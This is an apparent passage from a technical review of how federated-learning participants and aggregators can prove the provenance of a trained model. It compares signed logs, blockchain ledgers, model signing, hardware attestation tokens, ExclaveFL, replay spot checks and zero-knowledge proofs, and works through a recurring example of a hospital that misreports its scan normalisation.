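AuditFL, the scheme in which volunteers pay deposits, has the most detailed figures. With *N* participants and *R* rounds, a run needs 2 + *R*(2*N* + 2) + *N* blockchain transactions, or 5,026 for 200 participants and 12 rounds. In every round, each participant reserves a place and publishes the identifier of its update, while the aggregator funds the reward and closes the round. The remaining transactions set up the task and pay the participants.

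Models and updates took up 144.9 MiB outside the blockchain in that run, while their identifiers took up only 0.163 MiB. Blockchains like Ethereum measure computing work in units called gas, and the run used 829.7 million units. Each participant used about 300,000 units per round to reserve a place and publish an update. Balla and Lalis give no amount in money because the price of gas depends on the network. They also used a local test blockchain, so their results don't include the delays of a public one.

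AuditFL did not change the model's accuracy, as expected when the runs with and without it combine the same updates. In tests with 50 participants, every round finished even when half of the updates were missing or unusable, and final accuracy changed by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

An auditor can fetch the updates from any AuditFL round, recombine them and compare the result's digest with the published one. The aggregator can still ignore an update or average wrongly, but doing so leaves public evidence. Balla and Lalis consider this check weaker than a cryptographic proof but stronger than trusting a coordinator that provides no evidence. However, the individual updates have to stay available, and anyone who can fetch them can also try to extract private data from them.

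Larger models take longer to hash. In *Sentry* (2025), Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights stored at the same precision would take up to 19 minutes, and both sides would have to hash it in every round. Gan and Ghodsi hashed models up to 269 times faster by using graphics processors instead.

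These results support the claim that signed records add little overhead, at least for small models and once training takes longer than the bookkeeping. The evidence that they help auditors detect false claims is much weaker. None of the four evaluations had a party enter a plausible false claim to measure how often an auditor noticed, so the case for detection still rests on reasoning about which entries would conflict.

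### What a ledger adds to a signed log

Signatures stop the operator of a log from altering someone else's entry, but the operator can still delete entries, or rewrite its own after training and sign them again. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) proposes to prevent this by publishing one digest of the whole log on a blockchain.

The method uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest remains. With eight entries, pairing leaves four digests, then two, then one. A change to any entry changes the last digest, so a reader can check the log against the published digest. A hospital can also keep the log private and still prove that one entry belongs to it. For a log of 1,000 entries, it needs to reveal only that entry and ten digests.

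A published digest shows that a log has stayed the same since publication. The operator may still have edited the log beforehand, and any false entries become as permanent as the true ones. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* therefore goes too far in concluding that publishing the digest turns editable logs into evidence that nobody can deny.

A full ledger, with copies held by several parties, has two further advantages. Everyone sees the same entries in the same order, and the ledger can hold deposits, as in AuditFL. Three hospitals that know one another don't need a full ledger and could instead exchange a signed digest of the log after each round and keep the copies. If a hospital later presented a different log, it would not match the digest that hospital had signed.

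*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several arrangements between these extremes. An organisation can keep its log in a database that doesn't allow overwriting, or a neutral party can run a ledger for everyone. Organisations that won't share their raw logs can publish signed pointers instead. Each pointer gives an entry's location and a few non-sensitive details, such as a model version and a digest. An auditor can then check how the entries connect without reading their contents.

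Ledgers can omit events when people have to enter them, so it helps if software makes the entries automatically. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2026) describes a gateway that controls access to a server running Flower. For every request, the gateway logs the decision to allow or refuse, a reason code, and digests of the request and the credential. If the gateway refused hospital C's request, an auditor could find the refusal in this log, but not in one that listed only admitted updates.

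### Signing the finished model

Model signing extends the same approach to the files that leave the federation. A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, settings and, for a language model, a tokenizer that splits text into units. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and every signature would still be valid.

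Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the publisher signs a manifest, which lists the path and digest of every file. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with the list. According to CoSAI, separate digests let a computer hash several files at once and let recipients check only the files they use. Fine-tuning or compressing the model changes its bytes, so the result needs a new signature.

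If a publisher signs with the same key for years, a thief who copies it can also use it for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, uses short-lived keys instead. The signer proves their identity through an existing account, such as an email address or an automated GitHub process. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes. The signer signs the file and deletes the key. A timestamp or an entry in a public transparency log shows that the signer used the key before the certificate expired.

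The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a specification for signing models in this way. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Publishers can sign with Sigstore, their own certificates or an ordinary key pair, and the signature format is the same for all three.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, that would sign models automatically during upload. The firmest evidence of adoption is therefore one company's signatures on its own models.

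CoSAI defines three maturity levels. At the first, a signature protects the files and identifies the signer. At the second, signatures link a model to the models it came from. At the third, signed claims also describe how the publisher made the model and how it performs, and the recipient's software can reject a model whose claims break a policy. For the tumour model, the aggregator could reach the first level by signing the final weights, and the third by attaching the whole provenance record. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with the files before publication. CoSAI also lists federated learning among the technologies for which signing methods still need work.

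A signed statement can be false or incomplete, as Kainan and Hershman (2026) note in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal for signed records of what AI coding agents do.

CoSAI likewise says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or fairness. But it also says that signing makes producers immune to negligence claims. This is hard to accept, because if the tumour model harmed patients, the aggregator's signature would help prove that it had released the model.

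### Stolen keys and compromised software

Anyone who steals hospital B's key can sign anything in its name, and the signature will pass the check. An attacker who breaks into the system that builds the training software does not need to steal a key, because the legitimate owner's system will sign the malicious version. Critics conclude from such attacks that signatures are least reliable when people most need them.

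An attack on Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, shows what records can still do. Nesbitt (2026) describes it in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, a survey of sites where developers download code. Some of these sites publish signed statements about which automated process produced or uploaded a release. These statements are also called attestations, but they don't involve protected hardware.

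In December 2024, attackers got malicious code into Ultralytics' own release process. The first bad releases therefore had valid attestations, as the critics would predict. The attackers uploaded later releases with a leaked access token, and those had no attestations. Investigators could therefore tell which releases had come through the compromised process and which had been uploaded with the token.

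In *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), Nesbitt argues that designers should assume some part of a system is already compromised and limit what an attacker can do with it. The Update Framework, a system for distributing software safely, does this by dividing authority among several keys. The key on the most exposed server can only confirm that the list of files is up to date. To add or change a file, an attacker would need another key, which the owner can keep offline.

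Another system, in-toto, has each step of a build sign the digests of its inputs and outputs. Nesbitt applies it to xz, a compression tool whose release archive contained a backdoor absent from the public source code. A rule requiring the archive to match the source would have exposed the difference.

A federation has some of this protection because each party holds its own key. Someone with B's key can forge B's entries but not the aggregator's record of the same messages. A shared log also protects entries made before a theft. If a thief copies B's key after round 20, the others already hold B's first 20 entries, so the thief cannot replace them or add a backdated one. If B discovers the theft after round 30, the hospitals can return to the model from round 20, give B a new key and repeat ten rounds, but only if they can establish when the theft happened. B could also invent a theft to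 disown an entry it regrets.

Dating a signature can fail too. In *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, the security company Chainguard disclosed that Sigstore had accepted a defective public key under which one fixed signature was valid for every file. A timestamp on that signature therefore appeared to date any new file to the original ten-minute window, and a single stolen login credential was enough to sign files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

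### Hospital B under signed records

If hospital B's logging software hashes the settings file in use, a rule catches the technician's mistake in round 12, and the federation loses one round instead of 39.

If B lies, it logs 5c1e94a3 every time and no rule fails. The aggregator correctly confirms that B's update arrived with the digest a6f35d92, but this gives no information about normalisation. The record is consistent for all 50 rounds even though the model is faulty.

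Supporters of signed records would point out that B has signed 39 false entries and cannot withdraw them. An employee who kept a copy of the real settings file could contradict all of them. An auditor who visited B could ask for the scans with the digest 3be87f10. B might still have the old, normalised scans, but it would have to explain why training on them didn't produce the updates it sent.

Whether this deters B depends on how likely exposure is. If the federation audits each hospital with 5% probability and an audit always uncovers such a lie, lying costs B more on average than the €5,000 it saves. If an audit uncovers only one such lie in three, the chance of exposure falls to 1.7%, which is below the 2.5% threshold, so B again saves more by lying than it expects to lose.

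## The case for hardware attestation

Hospital B can benefit from lying because all the evidence about how it prepared its scans comes from B itself. An auditor who visits months later has to reconstruct the preparation from old files and staff memories. Supporters of hardware attestation want to collect the evidence on B's machine during training.

B's signature shows only what B claimed, and no other party sees the scans. But B's processor runs the software that prepares them, and many server processors can now measure the software they load and sign the result with a key that the chip is designed to keep from its owner. To lie about that software, B would have to defeat the hardware, which takes much more skill than entering an old digest in a log.

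Attestation also makes violations more likely to be caught. The aggregator can require a token from every hospital, rather than auditing one in twenty, and refuse updates from any that fails the check. The scans stay at the hospitals, because the token contains only digests and a few details of the machine.

### Making and checking a token

Suppose hospital B runs its training software in a trusted execution environment, and the aggregator wants to know whether it is the approved version. In the notation of Rizzini and colleagues, the exchange goes as follows:

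1. As the software loads, the hardware computes a measurement, *m* = *H*(code, configuration, initial state). *H* is a hash function, so *m* is a digest of everything the hardware loaded.
2. The aggregator sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the challenge together, along with any data *u* that the software wants to include: token = Sign(hardware key; *m*, challenge, *u*).
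4. The aggregator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It then checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that *m* equals the reference value, which is the measurement that the approved software should give.

B's token might look like this:

```
ATTESTATION TOKEN, hospital B
challenge                7f03c9ae51d2604b
measurement              sha256 2ac95e71
debugging                disabled since start-up
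data from the software   public key, sha256 94e1b60d
signed by                processor key, certified by the chip maker
```

Without the challenge, B could install different software and keep presenting a token from last month. The reference value usually comes from whoever built the approved software, and anyone with the same code can recompute it. The extra data is often a public key that the software just generated. The aggregator can then treat later messages signed with that key as coming from the measured software, as long as the private key stays secret.

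"Configuration" in this formula covers only the settings that the hardware measured while loading the software, such as start-up options. If B's program opens a separate settings file later, that file isn't part of *m*.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for these exchanges. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call B's machine the attester. A verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party decides how to act on the result. The aggregator could play both roles or hire an outside service as verifier. An endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The aggregator therefore has to trust several companies instead of B's word. For example, if the software's builder publishes the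 wrong reference value, the verifier will accept the wrong program.

One measurement rarely covers a whole machine. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system before starting it. The chain can continue to the applications, but each measurement is only as reliable as the layer that made it. If the chain stops at the operating system, the token contains no information about B's training program.

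### What tokens contain

The IETF also has a standard format for attestation tokens. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines fields for the challenge (at least 64 random bits), the measurements, and the result of comparing each measurement with its reference value. The result can be a success, a failure, "not run" or "absent". Other fields give the time since the machine last started and the number of times it has started.

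The token's debugging field has five possible values. Debugging tools let someone inspect or change a program's memory, so it matters whether they have been off since the machine started or are just off now. If the value is only "disabled", a technician could have switched the tools on earlier, edited the model and switched them off again.

Lundblade and colleagues make none of these fields mandatory. Each application decides which ones a valid token needs, and devices may protect the signing key with only simple software defences. A federation that requires only "an attestation token" has therefore required very little, so it also needs to list the fields, the acceptable values and the acceptable hardware.

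Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the work in training large models, now produce tokens too. NVIDIA uses the IETF format and returns one overall token for each request, plus a separate one for each device. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a device's token contains:

- the GPU's model and a unique identifier
- the versions of its driver and firmware
- whether its certificates are valid
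- whether the challenge matches
- whether the measurements match their reference values
- whether secure boot and debugging are on.

The GPU's attestation tokens have no field for the dataset, the training program or the learning rate. If a hospital trained the tumour model in the morning and mined cryptocurrency in the afternoon, the tokens would differ only in the challenge.

Even the driver is only partly covered. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reports that the check still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. According to the reply, the GPU measures its own firmware, including firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. The driver runs on the main processor, so that processor's token has to cover it.

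A hospital that trains on a GPU therefore needs two kinds of evidence. Intel describes a set-up in which its own service checks the protected virtual machine and NVIDIA's service independently checks the GPU. Xia and Yu (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a format that would combine both results for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The proposal was still a draft in May 2026.

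### The objection to start-up tokens

Some supporters of attested hardware think that ordinary tokens are the wrong evidence for federated learning. In *ExclaveFL*, Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) point out that the hardware measures the software when it starts, whereas claims about a trained model depend on what happened afterwards. A token usually doesn't include a digest of the dataset, because the data may not be available when the software loads. To connect the token with the finished model, an auditor would have to rerun the attested program and check whether it produced the same model.

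Asking for a new token every round doesn't solve this. The challenge would be fresh, but *m* would still describe the software as it was at start-up, so *m* would be the same in rounds 1 and 12 even if B had replaced all its scans in between.

Their other objection is that protected memory can leak secrets. In many designs, the token certifies a key that the software keeps in this memory and uses to send its updates. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to read such memory from outside, for example by observing a program's timing or power use. A participant who obtained the key could train however it liked and send the result over a connection that still appeared to be attested.

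### A record for every step

Guo and colleagues built ExclaveFL, called VerifiableFL in earlier versions, to address both objections. It runs each training step in an "exclave", an environment that stops anyone from changing the code or data inside but isn't designed to keep them secret. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor that ordinary software can't reach. The lack of secrecy matters little to hospital B, since the scans on its machine are its own. An exclave would not suit a company that wanted to hide its model's weights from the hospitals.

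The software asks the security processor for a signature at the end of every step instead of once at the start. Each signed record binds the digests of the step's inputs, its code and its outputs. If the three hospitals used ExclaveFL, the records for an honest round 11 might include these, in simplified form:

```
PREPARATION, hospital B
inputs    original scans 1f6ac8d3, settings 5c1e94a3
code      b7e4120c
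output    prepared scans 3be87f10

TRAINING, hospital B, round 11
inputs    model 4d8b13fa, prepared scans 3be87f10
code      2ac95e71
output    update 90e7c2b5

AGGREGATION, round 11
inputs    updates 37d1f08e, 90e7c2b5, c46a92fb
code      5f90d3a8
output    model e20f6b7d
```

The digests are like those in an ordinary signed log, but B no longer chooses what to record. The hardware signs them as parts of one event, so the record shows that this program, with these settings, produced that output from these scans.

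To include a dataset, a hospital packages it as a disk image with a Merkle tree. The system checks every block that the training program reads against the tree, so the hospital cannot register one set of scans and train on another. The record contains the tree's final digest combined with a random number. This commits the hospital to the dataset without the auditor needing to see the scans.

An auditor then joins the records into a graph. Each record *v* has a set of inputs, in(*v*), and a set of outputs, out(*v*). The auditor first discards any record whose signature fails and then draws an arrow from record *y* back to record *x* whenever

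in(*y*) ∩ out(*x*) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one input of *y* is an output of *x*. In the example, an arrow leads from the aggregation to B's training through 90e7c2b5, and another from B's training to its preparation through 3be87f10. Starting from the finished model, the auditor can follow the arrows back to the original scans and compare the graph with the one that the agreed procedure should produce. The table shows how different departures from the procedure would appear.

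| Departure from the procedure | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| B changes its training program | A code digest that is not on the approved list |
| Someone alters B's update on its way to the aggregator | An aggregation input that matches no output |
| The aggregator leaves out A's update | A connected graph with an arrow missing |
| B skips a step that adds protective noise | An arrow that goes straight from aggregation to training |
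| C changes its scans between rounds | A new dataset digest in C's training record |
| B trains on scans that it never prepared | A dataset digest that no preparation record has as its output |

The auditor, who could be a participant, a customer or a regulator, doesn't have to trust the service that stores the records. If the service's operator alters a record, its signature no longer verifies, and if the operator deletes one, the graph has a gap.

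ExclaveFL can detect departures from the procedure but not prevent them, and a participant can always refuse to produce records. It also does not detect harmful data that was in the dataset before training began.

Another gap is that each record proves only that the code produced this output from these inputs at least once. If the training program makes random choices, B could run it five times, submit the update it liked best and withhold the other four records. The graph would look complete, because nothing in it depends on the discarded runs. A federation could prevent this by fixing the random choices in advance and recording them as an input.

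### What ExclaveFL costs

Guo and colleagues tested ExclaveFL on rented Azure machines, with four participants, ten rounds and federated averaging. Each participant added protective noise to its updates. They compared ExclaveFL with NVIDIA FLARE on unprotected machines, and with FLARE in ordinary protected virtual machines, which provide only start-up tokens.

| Model | Task | Slowdown with start-up tokens | Slowdown with ExclaveFL |
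|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 (82 million weights) | Predicting Wikipedia text | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | Predicting Wikipedia text | under 4% | under 10% |
| MobileBERT (25 million) | Finding disease names in medical abstracts | 4% | 5% |
| BERT (110 million) | Finding disease names in medical abstracts | 4% | 9% |
| VGG9 | Classifying small photographs | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet | Classifying small photographs | 7% | 11% |

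The overhead stayed below 12% for every model. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data took 687 milliseconds. Much of the overhead came from moving the model between steps, because each step runs in its own virtual machine. The two GPT models trained on GPUs and the others on CPUs.

Data preparation can also be attested with little added time. In one test, each participant first ran a program that removed abusive passages from its text. This took 257 seconds and added 2% to the time for training GPT-2. In an audit of artificial records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, checking every signature and building the graph took 19 seconds. The records filled 162 megabytes.

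These figures are encouraging for hospital-sized models, but they provide little evidence about training at the scale of the US nuclear laboratories, whose largest models have more than 500 times as many weights as GPT-2. The experiments also measured speed rather than detection, so the argument for detection depends on the logic of the graph.

The full design doesn't exist yet on real hardware. On the AMD processors that Guo and colleagues used, software in a protected virtual machine needs a secret key to communicate with the security processor. An exclave must not depend on such a secret, so they propose a page of memory that only the exclave and the security processor can access. That requires a small change to AMD's proprietary firmware, which they could not modify.

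The prototype instead uses a virtual security chip, a program that runs inside the same virtual machine as the training software but with higher privileges. The real security processor certifies this program's signing key when the machine starts. Guo and colleagues describe the resulting guarantees as slightly weaker, but the difference matters to their argument because the signing key is now in the virtual machine's memory, and exclaves were invented to keep keys out of such memory.

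### Google's keyboard

Google already uses attested hardware to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. ExclaveFL leaves evidence for an auditor to check later, while Google's system, which the company described in September 2026, makes data unreadable to any program that fails the check. It works in five steps:

1. Google writes the training program and an access policy. The policy contains the program's full text and the digests of the software that may run it, and Google publishes it in a transparency log.
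2. Each phone obtains an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in trusted execution environments. The phone checks that both the policy and the key service's software appear in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. When training begins, a server presents its measurements to the key service. These cover its firmware, operating system and application. The service releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match the policy.
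5. The server runs the program. If it needs help from other servers, it checks their measurements before giving them any data.

The servers now do the training, but Google still calls this federated learning. The definition it proposed in 2024 depends on who controls the data and its uses rather than where the data is stored.

The change has practical benefits. When Daly and colleagues trained a Japanese language model with the old system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed in 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with this model as with the existing one. The new model also had a privacy budget one-third the size, which much more strictly limits what it can reveal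 about any one person. Most of these gains come from collecting the data before training starts, which lets Google spread each phone's contributions evenly over the rounds. Attestation made this early collection acceptable because Google's staff can't read the uploads. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million weights.

The system gives outsiders strong evidence about privacy. They can read the program and see, for example, that it stops if the privacy loss would exceed a fixed limit. The evidence about provenance is less complete, because the program can load parameters while it runs, and these don't appear in the log. An outsider can see how the program uses a parameter but not its value. This is enough to confirm a privacy limit written into the program, whatever the parameters are. But if the learning rate is one of those parameters, outsiders can't learn its value from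 the log. Google can also load the code that transforms each user's data in the same way, which keeps that code private.

A policy also shows only what is allowed to run. If the log contains three policies for a keyboard model, a reader knows that only those three programs could have decrypted the data, but not whether Google ran all of them, how many attempts each took, or which resulting model reached people's phones. The key service stores the latest state of each run so that nobody can restart training from an old point and release extra results about the same people, but this record is not a public history of the runs.

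### Chains of attested steps

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a paper by Intel researchers, describes a framework that applies a similar idea to every stage of a model's life, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. Each stage runs in a trusted execution environment and ends with a signed record of its inputs, outputs and operations. The record also contains the digest of the previous stage's record, so a buyer can trace a model back through several companies. The framework writes the records in C2PA's manifest format and stores them in a transparency log based on Sigstore's.

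In preliminary tests on two language models, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. It assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and that the log operator is honest. Spoczynski and colleagues note that support for attesting GPUs was still limited, which matters for most large models. Atlas isn't specific to federated learning, but a federation could use it to link the tumour model to whatever a hospital later builds from it.

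### Hospital B with attested hardware

How much attestation would have helped in round 12 depends on where hospital B normalises its scans. If B uses imaging software on an ordinary workstation and then copies the results to an attested server, an ordinary token matches in all 50 rounds. The server is running the approved training program, and the token doesn't cover the workstation.

Moving normalisation onto the attested server isn't enough either if the program reads its settings from a file after start-up. The technician's update changes the file but not the measurement, so the token still matches. The token would reveal the fault only if the measured software included the settings and the aggregator requested a new token after the server restarted with the changed settings.

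A system like Google's would take the choice away from B. The hospitals would upload encrypted scans, and one published program would normalise all of them. But the law or the hospitals' contracts may forbid the upload. And if the program loaded its normalisation setting while it ran, one wrong value could switch normalisation off for all three hospitals without changing anything in the public log.

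ExclaveFL fits the case best because it can give the preparation step its own record. After the technician's update, B's new preparation record would contain the settings digest d47a08c6 instead of 5c1e94a3, and its training record would contain the scans digest 88c2d95e instead of 3be87f10. An auditor's rules would catch both changes. If the aggregator applied the rules before averaging, it could leave B's update out of round 12, so the changes would never affect the shared model.

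The outcome is the same if B switched normalisation off on purpose. B can type an old digest into a log, but it can't get the security processor to sign 5c1e94a3 for a step that used another file. If B skips the attested preparation, its training record has an input that no approved step produced, and if it withholds the record, the graph has a gap. B would almost certainly be caught if it lied to save server time.

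To get this protection, the hospitals would have to replace their ordinary servers or rent suitable ones, and move their imaging software into the attested environment. Hospital B could still cheat by attacking the hardware, which may be in its own server room, or by giving the approved program the wrong scans.

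## The case for checking the computation itself

Some researchers would rather not rely on signed records or tokens, because a record is only as reliable as its signer, and a token is only as reliable as the chip and the company that made it.

Training, however, is a calculation that other people can repeat. The model from round 11, B's prepared scans and the training program together determine B's update for round 12, so anyone who has all three can run the program and compare the result with the update B sent. If they differ, B's entry is false. B could not hide the mismatch with a stolen key or a broken chip, because neither changes the result of the calculation.

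An auditor who has the updates can easily check the aggregator's work by repeating the average, as in AuditFL. Local training is harder to check because it takes far longer and uses private scans. An auditor can replay the training or ask for a mathematical proof, which takes much less work to check than a replay and need not reveal the scans.

### Replay with spot checks

Replaying a whole training run costs as much as the original, so auditors would normally replay a random sample of its steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after the program has processed a small batch of examples. Suppose an auditor replays each step with probability *p*, and *k* of the steps are false. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The auditor therefore catches at least one with probability

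1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the auditor replays 1% of the steps, the formula gives these results:

| False steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so an auditor will almost certainly catch 500 false steps whether the run has a thousand steps or a million.

Small changes are much harder to catch. A trainer who needs only one false step will get away with it 99 times out of 100, and that step can do a lot of damage if the trainer uses it to swap in different weights. The auditor would have to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching a single false step, compared with 26% of the run for ten false steps and 3% for 100. Spot checks therefore work well against trainers who cheat to save work, since they save more with every false step, but poorly against saboteurs, who may need only one.

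The trainer must also commit to every step before learning which ones the auditor will replay, and must not be able to keep restarting the run until the sample misses the false steps. When comparing results, the auditor must allow for small numerical differences between honest runs.

Jia and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. The trainer saves copies of the model during training, and a verifier repeats the training between some of them. Saving these copies is slow for a large model, and researchers later showed that proofs could be faked.

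Replay can also settle a dispute between two parties who each ran the whole calculation and got different results. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how an arbiter can do this with little work. Each party commits to its intermediate results, and the arbiter asks both for the one halfway through. If these match, their calculations diverged in the second half of the run; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The arbiter keeps halving the range until one step remains, which takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million steps. The parties agree on that step's input but disagree on its output, so the arbiter replays only that step.

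Some blockchain systems already use this method to settle disputes over ordinary programs, and a system called Verde extends it to training. Verde catches even a single false step, as long as one honest party has repeated the entire run. But that party needs all the training data, and the hospitals formed a federation because they can't share theirs.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid saving a copy of the model at every step. A recording program runs alongside the training software and stores short fingerprints instead:

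1. Before each step, the recorder computes fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the optimiser state (running figures that the training software uses to size each adjustment).
2. The training software carries out the step, and the recorder fingerprints the new weights and optimiser state.
3. The recorder adds the digest of the previous entry and signs the new one. It then replaces its signing key, so that someone who steals the current key can't re-sign earlier entries.
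4. It derives a random number from the entry and some secret material, and this number decides whether it replays the step.
5. If it does, it runs the step again from the original inputs. It compares the new weights' fingerprint, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded values.

The recorder makes the fingerprint of the weights by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed random table with fewer columns and hashing the result. If the random table has *l* columns, any change that leaves the fingerprint intact must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the same row. A trainer therefore can't hide a change to just a few weights. Anyone with the finished model can also recompute its fingerprint and look for it in the chain.

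Liu and Sharma tested language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they split across two graphics processors, recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. When 1% of steps were replayed, the system almost always detected training text that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The measured detection rates closely matched the predicted ones.

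They also tried to change a model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint detected every altered version they report. This experiment matters because the mathematical guarantee is weaker than the spot-check formula. If a trainer found a change that the fingerprint missed, a replay would detect it only if the one weight being compared happened to be among those altered.

The scheme also depends on a trusted recorder that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate the recorder, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the record. In the version they timed, the recorder is protected by obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its secrets are hard to find. They call this an engineering assumption. Their formal proofs assume a recorder that produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly, which would be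 slower.

Anyone who broke the obfuscation could sign a false chain, including records of replays that never took place. A remote verifier therefore still relies on a protected program on the trainer's machine, much as with hardware attestation, and obfuscated software is probably easier to attack than a chip. The scheme is still an improvement on an ordinary log.

### Replaying private data

The recorder has to run at hospital B because the scans are there. If the other hospitals don't trust the recorder, someone else must replay B's training, which requires the scans.

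An auditor could visit B and run the replay on a separate computer. This keeps the scans in the building, but each hospital has to admit the auditor and keep every version of its prepared data until the audit is over. The replay could also run in a trusted execution environment on the aggregator's server. Rizzini and colleagues describe a system that replays a random sample of each participant's training this way and accepts the update only if the results match. A check takes about 21 seconds for VGG19, an image model. However, the data has to leave the hospital, and the hospitals must again trust a chip.

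Under secure aggregation, the aggregator holds only B's masked update. To compare it with a replay, the auditor also needs the mask or the original update.

*Training Witnesses* doesn't solve these problems, because its experiments each involved one trainer. A federation would need a separate chain for every participant, plus evidence about the aggregation. The data fingerprints would also need to change, because they let a reader test whether a particular passage was in the training text. This is useful for finding leaked exam questions but a privacy risk if the text consists of patients' notes.

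### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Hospital B might prove, without revealing its scans, that it has a set of scans matching its published commitment and that running the agreed program on them turns model e20f6b7d into update a6f35d92.

It may seem strange that checking a calculation can take less work than repeating it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, gives a simple example. Suppose B says that it multiplied A by B and got this result:

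```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     claimed product = 19 22
    3 4         7 8                       43 51
```

The last number should be 50. To detect the mistake without multiplying the matrices, the verifier picks a random list of numbers, say (1, 1). Multiplying B by this list gives (11, 15), and multiplying A by that result gives (41, 93). Multiplying the claimed product by (1, 1) gives (41, 94), so the claimed product is wrong. The list (1, 0) would have missed the error, but a few more random lists make a miss very unlikely. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications by the usual method, while each check takes three million. Rūsiņš Freivalds described random checks like this in the 1970s.

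A proof of training turns an entire training step into equations and applies random checks to them. The prover first commits to all the numbers in the calculation, so it can't adjust them to suit the checks, and the verifier works with the commitments instead of the numbers. Producing the proof takes a lot of work because every operation needs its own equations, including operations that are awkward to express as sums and products, such as replacing each negative number with zero. Rizzini and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about 100 times as much work to prove as a single use of the finished model.

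*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image model. If hospital B processes ten scans at a time, its 300 scans make 30 steps per round. At Kaizen's speed, B would spend seven and a half hours on proofs in every round, and almost 16 days over 50 rounds. Hospital C, with twice as many scans, would need a month.

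Other systems are faster. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes less than a second per step for a model with 10 million weights, although they consider even this too slow for practical use.

Training fewer weights also helps. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) use LoRA, which freezes a language model and trains only small added matrices. They report that proving takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and that a verifier can check the final proof for the whole run in under 200 milliseconds. They replace some operations with approximations that are easier to prove, which makes the model 2% to 3% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. The proof also ties the run to a signed-off list of data sources and preparation steps. But if the list says that B's scans are normalised, the verifier still has to trust B about this unless the proof also covers the normalisation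 program.

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by leaving the training steps out of the proof. The trainer commits to a finished language model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof shows how good the model is but gives no evidence about how the trainer produced it, although the paper calls the method a "proof of training".

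### Proving that an update obeys a rule

A federation may not need proof of every step if it can define rules for an acceptable update. In *PoCoFL*, the participants agree on these rules in advance, and each participant then proves that its update obeys them.

Under the rule for ordinary federated learning, a hospital commits to its dataset and proves that it has correctly reported the number of examples in it. It also proves that the model with its update applied makes sufficiently small errors on the same data. A hospital that had committed to 600 scans could no longer claim 6,000 to get more weight in the average, though it could have padded the dataset with invented scans before committing. The rule doesn't cover the training itself, so the hospital could have produced the update some other way.

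The aggregator proves that it used every recorded update exactly once, with the right weight. It could still leave an update out of the record, so a participant would need a shared log or a signed receipt to show that it sent the update.

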